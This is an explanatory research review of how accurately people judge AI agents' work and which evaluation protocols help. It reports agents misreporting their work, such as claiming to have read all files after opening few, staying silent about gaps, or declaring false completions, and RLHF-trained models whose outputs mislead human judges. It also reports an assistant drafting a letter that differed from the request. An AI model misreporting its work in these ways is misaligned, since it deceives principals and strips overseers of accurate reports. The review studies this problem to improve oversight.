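# Judging whether AI work met its goals: which evaluation protocols make the judgment more accurate

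## What does it mean to judge AI work accurately, and how can the judgment go wrong?

People and companies now give AI systems whole tasks, such as writing a market report, writing a program, or reading and condensing a folder of documents. An *agent* is software that carries out such a task over many steps, opening files and running other programs as it goes. When the agent has finished, somebody has to judge whether the result is what they wanted. Researchers care about this judgment partly because people act on work they have accepted, and partly because developers train AI models on human judgments, so a mistaken judgment can reward bad work. An evaluation protocol is a fixed procedure for making the judgment.

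Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to read her 40 supplier contracts and list every one that renews automatically. She is the *principal*, the person or organisation that sets the AI a task and judges the result. She wants a complete list so that she can cancel some of the contracts before they renew. The agent produces a two-page document that lists three contracts. It also sends a *work report*, the AI's own account of what it did and achieved, which is usually its final message. In it, the agent writes that it went through all 40 contracts and found three that renew automatically. She reads both, finds nothing odd, files the list, and concludes that the work met its goal.

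Suppose a fourth contract renews automatically. She may have had everything she needed to notice the omission but missed it because the document looked professional, or because seeing it had half convinced her that only the large contracts mattered. Or the agent may have opened only 31 files but reported opening 40. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the other. For example, writing down her goal beforehand would not have revealed that nine files were never opened.

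### Accuracy and its two errors

A verdict can only be wrong relative to something. That something is the *reference answer*, the independently established truth about whether a piece of work is correct, and *accuracy* is the share of verdicts that agree with it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, write the idea as a formula:

$$V(H,C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{A}\left(s_H,\; y^*(o, z_H)\right)\right]$$

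Here $o$ is what the agent $C$ delivered, $z_H$ is what the person $H$ wanted, $s_H$ is that person's verdict and $y^*$ is the true one. $\mathcal{A}$ measures agreement between the two verdicts, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tasks. Wang and colleagues call $V$ verifiability. It depends on both the person and the agent, since work that is hard to inspect lowers it even for a careful judge. The true verdict also depends on $z_H$, so a list of the three large contracts would be a success for somebody who wanted only those.

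Two kinds of mistake lower accuracy. A *false acceptance* is judging that work met its goal when it failed, and its rate is the share of flawed work that the judge accepts. A *false rejection* is judging that work failed when it met its goal, and its rate is the share of good work that the judge rejects. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate websites for simulated users, measured false acceptances on 800 failed tasks that required the agent to take some action on a site. The simulated users judged 56% of these tasks done at delivery, and 27% after a check of the site's actual state.

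*Over-reliance* is narrower than false acceptance. It means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong and the person would have done better without it. The last condition matters because people also make mistakes without AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with and without an AI assistant. On difficult sentences that the assistant got wrong, people working without it were right 61.5% of the time, so only errors above the remaining 38.5% count as over-reliance.

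Over-reliance is also a behavior rather than a feeling. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a doctor who adopts a wrong AI diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms. Either might distrust the tool and still accept its output to save time.

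### How judges mislead themselves

People grading AI work can change their criteria as they see more outputs, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call *criteria drift*. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, they watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Two practitioners initially required all extracted items to be proper nouns, but wanted to change "all" to "most" after seeing outputs that broke the rule to varying degrees. Some of this drift looks like learning, since participants also noticed kinds of bad output they had not thought of, and the paper compares them to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they grade exams. But if graders loosen their criteria to fit the outputs they see, more of those outputs will pass. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some themes faded from people's criteria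 once they saw concrete outputs, but does not determine how much of this was drift and how much was a reasonable response to the particular texts. Neither study establishes how many judgments these shifts make wrong.

Judges can also be influenced by who they are told wrote the work. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, found that AI judges picked the AI-written text 49.4% of the time without author labels and 29.8% of the time with correct labels. But when Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label, average ratings did not shift systematically. Readers who liked AI more were more willing to recommend a story with the AI label.

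Judgments can also go wrong when people don't check the work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes delivered correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some misread evidence of it.

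A larger survey supports this, though it relies on what people remember doing. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 accounts by scientists of a task they had given to an AI tool. About half mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably correlated with the checks they reported, but it was correlated with their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

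### When the AI's account misleads

A careful judge can still go wrong if the work report is false. An *unfaithful claim* is a statement in a work report that the records of the work contradict or do not support. For an agent, the main record is the *action log*, a step-by-step account of what it did, including its tool calls and their results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs on tasks much like the owner's, where an agent had to review a set of files. When reviews were incomplete, agents often misreported this or failed to disclose it. The paper's criterion doesn't require knowing whether the agent meant to deceive. It also doesn't depend on the quality of the delivered work, so an agent can overclaim while getting the answer right.

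Smyth and colleagues also count silence about a gap as misleading, and an experiment in Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) suggests why they should. Participants played investors who had decided to pull out of a startup and told an AI assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. The full letter was in the chat, but nothing marked it as different from the request. Forty-five people sent it, seven sent a real cancellation, and eight sent nothing.

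Eleven of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted cancellation, and those are clear false acceptances. The other 34 are harder to classify. They said they now preferred suspension, but so did 43.3% of the people whose assistant had written the letter they asked for, and Yang recorded final intentions only after the letters had gone out. Some of the 34 may have changed their minds on their own, and others may have adjusted their wishes to the letter. The assistant in this experiment followed a script, but live models behaved similarly in a separate test. Six models were asked to write to a board that a company would stay private, and in 36 of 90 total runs the email announced a pause or delay instead.

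### Where reference answers come from

The owner has no reference answer, because she would not need the agent if she had one. Experimenters have to construct one, mostly in three ways.

For software, researchers use hidden tests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test is a short check that runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right one. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The human judges had ten minutes and typically wrote a few simple tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed all of those. Tests that the AI wrote alongside its code are also a poor reference because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they are no longer independent evidence, and the user must check whether the tests, as well as the code, capture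 the intention.

Review tasks need planted defects so that evaluators know what an agent should find. Before running any agent, Smyth and colleagues hid between one and four problems in each set of files and recorded the exact lines needed to find each one. They then confirmed that a model shown only the relevant files reported the problem, and that it stopped doing so once they removed the defect. This gives evaluators firm knowledge of the planted defects but not of any other flaws in the files.

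Where neither method fits, researchers use expert labels. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit, while the judges had three minutes. Jain and colleagues used labels from high-quality raters for 1,918 sentences. Such labels can be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 30 agent runs that human annotators had marked as successful, and rejected eight of them. The annotators may have erred, or the second reading may have been stricter about what the task required. When a label is wrong, a judge who gives the correct answer is marked as mistaken.

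### Satisfaction, confidence and speed

Satisfaction ratings can be a poor substitute for expensive reference answers, because people may be satisfied with work that failed. In *GAUGE* (2026), a human panel rated conversations in which AI agents handled tasks such as retail and airline requests for simulated users. The agents had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the panel's satisfaction was no evidence of success. *PersonaCUABench* also found the opposite mismatch, in which users were dissatisfied with fully completed tasks.

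Approval can rise while the quality of the work stays about the same. Wen and colleagues trained two models, much smaller than current ones, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for producing the kind of output people approve of. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed.

Confidence and speed are also poor signs that a judgment is accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Faster checking at equal accuracy is still useful, but the added confidence was unwarranted.

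### One hundred pieces of work

A single accuracy figure can be misleading because it doesn't show which kinds of mistakes a judge makes. Suppose 30 of 100 pieces of AI work are flawed. Judge A accepts everything, so she is 70% accurate even though she catches none of the flawed pieces. Judge B accepts 60 of the 70 good pieces and rejects 24 of the 30 flawed ones, so he is 84% accurate. He accepts 6 of the 30 flawed pieces, a false acceptance rate of 20%, and rejects 10 of the 70 good ones, a false rejection rate of about 14%.

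Next, let the AI improve until only 5 pieces in 100 are flawed, and leave both judges exactly as they were. If $p$ is the share of flawed work, $a$ the false acceptance rate and $r$ the false rejection rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)(1-r) + p(1-a).$$

| | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy, 30 in 100 flawed | Accuracy, 5 in 100 flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100% | 0% | 70% | 95% |
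| Judge B | 20% | 14% | 84% | about 85% |

Judge A now looks much better than Judge B, although A has still never caught a flaw and B catches four of the five. At these error rates, A ranks above B whenever fewer than about 15 pieces in 100 are flawed, so the ranking depends on the AI's quality as much as on the judges'. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly notes that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system will perform well even if they can't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

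Which judge the owner should hire depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If 5 of 100 pieces are flawed, A passes all five and B passes only one, but B also rejects about 14 good pieces. B is the better choice if passing a flawed piece costs at least a little over three times as much as rejecting a good one.

A single score can hide which errors a judge makes. In the baseline condition of *HANSEL* (2026), a study of people checking the answers of web agents, participants submitted the right answer in 89.3% of trials when the agent had been right and in 60.7% when it had been wrong. An average of the two would conceal how often wrong answers got through. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared automatic verifiers, which are programs that judge work in place of people. On one set of tasks, the data could not separate two verifiers by F1, a single score that weights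 both errors equally, yet one of them wrongly failed about 45 more criteria on each pass through the tasks. The paper argues that the errors have different consequences in training, since accepting flawed work may reinforce it while rejecting good work may only slow learning, though it measured neither effect. It recommends publishing both error counts beside the single score. Anyone who claims that a protocol improves judgment should also report both error rates, because a protocol that only makes people more suspicious will cut false acceptances and raise false rejections.

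### Five remedies

Five procedures are meant to address the errors described so far. Stating the intended outcome before seeing the result should keep the judge from changing the criteria to fit what the AI delivers. In a *blind comparison*, the judge assesses pieces of work without knowing who or what produced each, which guards against reactions to the source. A *hindsight rating* is given after the judge has seen the work's real or simulated consequences, which should correct verdicts based on how good the work looked at delivery.

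The other two deal with the AI's account of its work. In a *spot audit*, someone other than the AI checks a random sample of its claims to catch unfaithful ones. With *raw evidence*, the judge has access to source documents, test output, files and quotations instead of the AI's summary or explanation of them. This should reduce over-reliance by giving the judge something to reason from that the AI did not write.

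## How often do AI systems misreport their work, and how often are people taken in?

These remedies take time, so their value depends on how common the problems are. Researchers have mostly measured false reports and false acceptances separately. Some compare AI systems' reports with logs, without showing the reports to anyone. Others give people flawed work and count how much of it they accept.

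### Files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues call their file-review test OverclaimBench. It has five tasks, and each asks for a one-page brief:

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores full payment-card numbers and returns them |
| Review of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 | Somebody has switched off the response to a fraud alarm |
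| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | The program checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next few weeks of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

They ran twelve models on these tasks. Eight were proprietary models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, which ran in their developers' command-line programs. The other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and all ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model tried each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts didn't pressure the agents to cut corners, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. Every folder fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take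 in at once) of every proprietary model, so length alone doesn't explain why those agents skipped files.

The action log records everything the agent's tools returned, so it shows which text reached the agent. For each file, the researchers picked out the lines that appear in no other file in the folder. They counted the file as opened if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output. A file name in a directory listing was not enough. Some agents handed part of the reading to subagents, which they started and directed, and the subagents' reading counted too. The rule is generous, since one line of a long file is enough. A program applied it, so the result doesn't show whether people can find the same gaps by reading the log.

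The agent left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those incomplete reviews it explicitly claimed to have read everything, in 213 it didn't mention the unopened files, and in 152 it admitted leaving them unopened. The first two groups count as misleading and make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews. Someone who receives a report doesn't know whether the review was complete, so the share of all reports is more useful to them. About 55% of all reports were misleading, and about 36% contained an explicit false claim.

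In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", after opening 175. The only defect it missed was in one of the 46 modules it hadn't opened.

Reports could also mislead without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't involve reading it, and the agent never saw 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 read only part of the proof collection in one run, but it said which 74 proofs it had gone through line by line and described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

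Every model gave misleading reports on more than half of the reviews it left incomplete, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports made explicit false claims, rather than just leaving the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. Counting only false statements would therefore have made Grok-4.6 look like the most honest of the twelve models. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to mislead once they had left a review incomplete.

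A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the incomplete reviews into the three groups by comparing the agent's final message and saved report with a list of the files whose content had and had not appeared in the log. It did not see the log, the folder or any raw tool output. The researchers ran this judge eight times on each incomplete review, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a complete review or merely failed to mention the gap, a distinction that doesn't affect the misleading share. But repetition can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, so the 80.4% is less certain than the 67.9%, which came from matching lines of text.

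OverclaimBench probably misses some false claims because its rule for what counts as opening a file is generous. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol opened all 240 proofs, saw 57% of their lines, and reported that it had read them all. The benchmark doesn't count this as misleading. Among runs that opened every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines.

However, Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding on purpose. Simpler collections of files did not reliably elicit false reports, so they used larger ones with evidence spread over several files. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. The rates come from long, tedious reviews, and agents may misreport short jobs much less often.

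### What the unopened files contained

An unopened file matters to the principal only if it holds something she needed to know. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects. Among those that hadn't, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and agents that didn't mention the gap missed 42.0%. Agents that admitted the gap missed 76.8%, but their readers had been warned that the review was incomplete.

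The false claims didn't cause these misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% when some or all of those lines had not. The 1.8% figure pools five tasks of unequal difficulty, so it may partly reflect which tasks the agents tended to cut short. The false claims do harm by removing the principal's reason to look again.

Making agents read more, by requiring them to use subagents, reduced misleading reports but did not eliminate them. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still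 fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

### Agents that build other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined reports on a harder kind of work. Coding agents had to build a new agent from a written requirement, add capabilities to an existing one, or raise an existing one's score on a benchmark. The coding agents could test their work on a few example cases, and the evaluators then ran each finished agent on cases its builder had never seen.

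Of the 42 final reports on tasks that involved building a new agent, 6 claimed completions that the builder's own records contradicted. So did 3 of the 19 reports on tasks that involved raising a score, for a combined rate of about 15%. All nine claimed that the work was complete, and no report that admitted partial failure conflicted with the records.

The agents that the builders delivered also misreported their work. Of the 33, all modified versions of existing agents, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or stored state contradicted. One was supposed to produce five categories of output, but it left four empty on every unseen case and declared its run complete. AI agents first labeled these failures, and the researchers reviewed the labels and counts.

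The 15% isn't directly comparable with the 36% of OverclaimBench reports that contained an explicit false claim, because the tasks and the methods of finding false claims differ. It also doesn't measure the quality of the work, which was often poor. The 50 attempts to build a new agent averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the unseen cases, and 20 scored zero. Eleven attempts had scored at least 90 on the example cases, but these averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. A builder could truthfully report the 90, and a principal who accepted the agent on that basis would be making a false acceptance. Comparing the report with the log would not expose the error, because the report would contain no unfaithful claim.

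False reports also occur outside such tests. In one sample of 435 real work reports, 37% contained an unfaithful claim. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the episodes where the agent's behavior departed from what the developer wanted. The 23% is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, so it doesn't measure how often developers should expect a false report.

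### Training on human approval

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. If the person or program that rewards a model sees only the final report, a report that claims a complete review may get a higher reward than one that admits a gap. They did not test this, but they point out that OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench.

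Wen and colleagues tested how such training affects human judges in the RLHF experiment where approval rose but correctness barely changed. Its two models had about 7 billion parameters each. People judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which version had produced them, and earned more for correct verdicts. For question answering, 35 people recruited through a freelancing site read a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's argument for one of them. For programming, ten students judged whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

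The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. One question-answering setup used a model trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used a model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' responses. In programming, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
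|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The error rate covers all outputs, while Wen and colleagues computed the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates are comparable. In the first setup, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

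Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the rise in errors. The judges used the full three minutes on questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, made more errors after training, so the rise didn't come from a few gullible people.

After training, the model's outputs were harder to judge. When answering questions, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained one's was more convincing, with details such as statistics, and it contradicted itself less. In programming tasks, the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's could pass all of the judge's tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, so judges found the logic harder to follow and relied more on their few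 tests.

Other researchers have disputed this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may come from major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The version on ICLR's blog notes that they do not question the general idea that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. A commenter on a forum post of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, wrote that an AI model had found truncated inputs in the original code, but the commenter had not checked this. If true, this would matter because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process),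 and a model that isn't given the relevant part of a passage can only improve its rhetoric.

Even without the bugs, the training only partly resembled practice. Developers do use preferences from Chatbot Arena as a signal, but the programming reward was much cruder. Wen and colleagues defended it by showing that it correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). But a developer with a full set of tests would have little reason to reward a program for passing the easiest two. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more correct and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

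The study is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading, and the dispute over its code weakens it further. It is better evidence of how often people accept wrong outputs. The judges had minutes to inspect the outputs, had money at stake in their verdicts and did not know the source. They still accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong outputs from before the disputed training, and between 48% and 70% of those from after it. Bugs in the training would change the explanation for that rise, but people approved those outputs either way.

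### Checking code that looks finished

*Looks Fine to Me* gives a more recent measure of false acceptance, with a coding agent that edited files directly. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and could all write basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with the agent, in two rounds of three. Each round contained one correct program, one visible failure and one silent defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to pass the supplied checks before handing in a task, and they were told that these checks covered only basic functionality.

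Of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and usable results, participants handed in 43 (61%) with the defect still there. They had recognized the problem in four of those 43 but failed to fix it, so the defect went unrecognized in about 55% of the 71 tasks. The rate depended heavily on the defect. One program, which merged overlapping classes in a timetable, also wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 participants fixed it. Another ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges, and nine of 12 fixed it. A different selection of defects from the six used here could therefore have given a much higher or lower overall rate.

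In 34 of the 43 tasks where the program did not meet every requirement, participants rated their confidence that it did at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a principal would learn little by asking herself whether she is sure.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 where they caught the defect and 3.49 where they missed it. These ratings were mainly useful for comparing the same person's checks across tasks, since some people give higher ratings than others. Time was a clearer sign, with people spending an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This doesn't show that more time would have helped the others, because finding a defect also creates work.

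Skill also mattered, with the six beginners resolving 16.7% of silent defects and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%, though these groups are small. In this sample, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share of defects resolved.

Participants saw their results after the first round, and some became suspicious. In the second round they resolved 51.4% of silent defects, up from 27.8%, yet their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 to 4.09). Visible failures may have had a similar but brief effect. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a correct program came in between, they resolved one of 11. The second group contained only six people, so this result only hints that one success can undo a person's caution. Laboratory conditions could also push the rates either way, because participants had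 reason to expect traps after the first round, but one said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

Few participants accepted the work without any check of their own. The researchers traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks:

| What the participant did | Number of tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the mandatory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
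| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people reran the example they were given, asked the agent to check its own work, or did something equally general. In five other tasks they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the actual defect, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't understand what it meant.

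Participants also did better in the second round because they recognized the defect more often (in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%). They made extra checks about as often as before (in 91.4% of tasks, against 91.7%). In the billing program, neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a canceled charge could reveal the missing refunds. A participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and know before looking at the output that the balance should be zero.

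## Does it help to state the intended outcome before seeing the result?

Knowing the right balance before looking exposed the missing refunds, and stating the intended outcome first turns that habit into a procedure. The principal writes down what would count as success and as failure. She then decides how to measure it by choosing the inputs to try, the files to open or the threshold the work must reach. She looks at the result only after that, and judges it against what she wrote.

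Before sending the task, the owner of the 40 supplier contracts could take a few minutes to define "renews automatically" as any contract that continues unless she gives notice, whatever its size, and write down two contracts she already knows renew this way. A list that omits either of them has failed, however professional it looks. If the agent skips nine files, she won't notice unless one of her two contracts is among them.

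### Precedents in hiring and medicine

In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), people assessed male and female applicants for jobs associated with one gender, such as police chief. The assessors decided that the job required whatever credentials an applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, even though they didn't rate men and women as having different strengths. When they committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. The experiment measured bias rather than accuracy, because nobody knew who would have made the better police chief.

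Medicine offers a larger but less controlled comparison. Researchers now commonly register clinical trials in a public database, naming in advance the main outcome by which they will judge the treatment. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Registration was strongly associated with the decline.

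One explanation is that researchers who hadn't committed to an outcome in advance could choose one that came out well. But other things also changed between the two periods. If ordinary care for heart disease improved, for example, a new drug would have had less room to show a benefit. And a drop in positive results means better accuracy only if many of the earlier ones were wrong.

A principal who hasn't stated the outcome she intends has the same freedom as a researcher who hasn't registered one. She can look over an agent's work, find something good about it, and conclude that this was what she wanted.

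### Confirming tests before seeing any code

Writing criteria from scratch is hard, and programmers often can't think of enough examples to pin down what they mean. TiCoder, a research prototype, generates examples for them to mark as right or wrong. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) introduce it with a request for a function that returns true if a string contains "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The programmer wants exactly two sequences, so `aa_bb` should return true and `aa_bb_cc` should return false. But the request doesn't rule out `aa_bb_cc`, so a language model may write a function that accepts it, and a programmer could easily approve that function because it matches the description.

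TiCoder deals with this before the programmer sees any code:

1. The programmer describes the function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of candidate tests, each consisting of an input and the output that the program should give.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and notes which programs pass.
4. It picks the most useful test and puts it to the programmer as a question, such as whether `aa_bb_cc` should return true.
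5. The programmer answers yes, no or undefined (the function isn't meant to handle that input). In a second version of TiCoder, the programmer supplies the correct output when the proposed one is wrong.
6. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and asks another question, such as whether `aa_bb` should return true.
7. After a fixed number of questions, it shows the programmer the remaining programs and the approved tests.

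The most useful test is the one that divides the remaining programs most evenly. If $G_t^+$ is the set of programs that pass test $t$ and $G_t^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}.$$

If one of three programs passes a test and two fail, the test scores 1/2. If all three pass, it scores 0, because a "yes" from the programmer would eliminate none of them. A test that splits a set of programs evenly scores 1, and either answer eliminates half of them.

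The programmer's answers matter because the model's tests can be wrong too. In an example by Fakhoury and colleagues, the model wrote three programs and three tests, and two of the tests were wrong. A program that mistakenly accepted a capital first letter passed all three tests. If TiCoder had ranked the programs by these tests without asking the programmer, that program would have come first.

### The experiment with 15 programmers

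Fakhoury and colleagues tested the procedure on 15 PhD students and professionals working at Microsoft. Each completed three tasks, each involving one short Python function. For every task, the researchers prepared five programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say whether any program was correct and, if so, which. They could run the programs but not edit them.

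Each participant did each task under a different condition. In the baseline, they saw all five programs at once, in random order. In the other two conditions, they first answered questions about two tests. In one, they confirmed or rejected a proposed output, and in the other, they supplied the output. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

| | No questions | Confirming or rejecting outputs | Supplying outputs |
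|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct verdicts | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Confidence (0–20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Confirming or rejecting outputs roughly doubled the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.001). Supplying outputs raised the share by less, and that increase was not statistically significant. The differences in time and confidence were not significant either. Workload fell significantly in both conditions. People who supplied outputs were about as confident as those who confirmed or rejected them, but they were right less often.

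Participants who had to work out the output themselves were right less often, partly because they made mistakes in doing so. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output confirmed it, but half of those who had to work it out wrote 3, the first gap inside the list. TiCoder then discarded every program that correctly returned 0, so the only right answer left for participants who wrote 3 was that none of the remaining programs was correct.

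Holding people to a stated outcome is risky because a judge who consistently applies a mistaken criterion will reject good work. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip questions they are unsure about. Proposed outputs carry a different risk, that people will accept wrong ones. Participants correctly confirmed a proposed output of 0, but the researchers suspect that some would not have caught an incorrect 3. In the underscore task, however, both tests had wrong outputs, including one in which `Hello_world` should return true, and everyone asked to confirm or reject them rejected both.

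### Better judgment or a shorter list

Participants may have judged the programs better partly because they had fewer to judge, not only because they had first stated what the programs should do. The researchers had chosen tests that would remove one or two of the faulty programs, so anyone who answered the questions correctly then saw three or four programs instead of five. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that the shorter list may be one reason for the lower workload.

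Shortening the list from five programs to three or four raises the accuracy of a random guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That gain is far smaller than the 44 points in the experiment, but people don't choose at random, and the removed programs may have been the most tempting. For the shorter list alone to raise accuracy from 0.40 to 0.84, the removed programs would have had to account for about 87% of the baseline's mistakes. This assumes that participants who would have chosen a removed program spread across the remaining options in proportion to those options' popularity.

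The few details available about the mistakes make this unlikely. In the underscore task, the three baseline participants who failed each chose a different wrong program, as did the two who failed in another task. If mistakes were spread out like this, removing one or two programs would have prevented only some of them.

The tests may have helped in two other ways. They clarified the request, which participants without them had trouble even asking about until they made up their own example. They also gave people something to run. Either could improve judgment without any commitment to an outcome, and the experiment can't separate these effects. To separate them, researchers could have people confirm the tests and then show them all five programs. If accuracy still rose well above 0.40, the shorter list could not explain the gain. Showing the tests to a second group after the programs would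 reveal whether the order matters.

Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on hundreds of programming problems with simulated users who always answered correctly. On one set of problems, asking a single question raised the share of first-ranked programs that were correct from 67.1% to 81.6% for one version of GPT-4. This is evidence that a correct answer helps TiCoder find a good program. The experiment didn't measure people's judgment, and the researchers treat the gain as an upper limit for real users.

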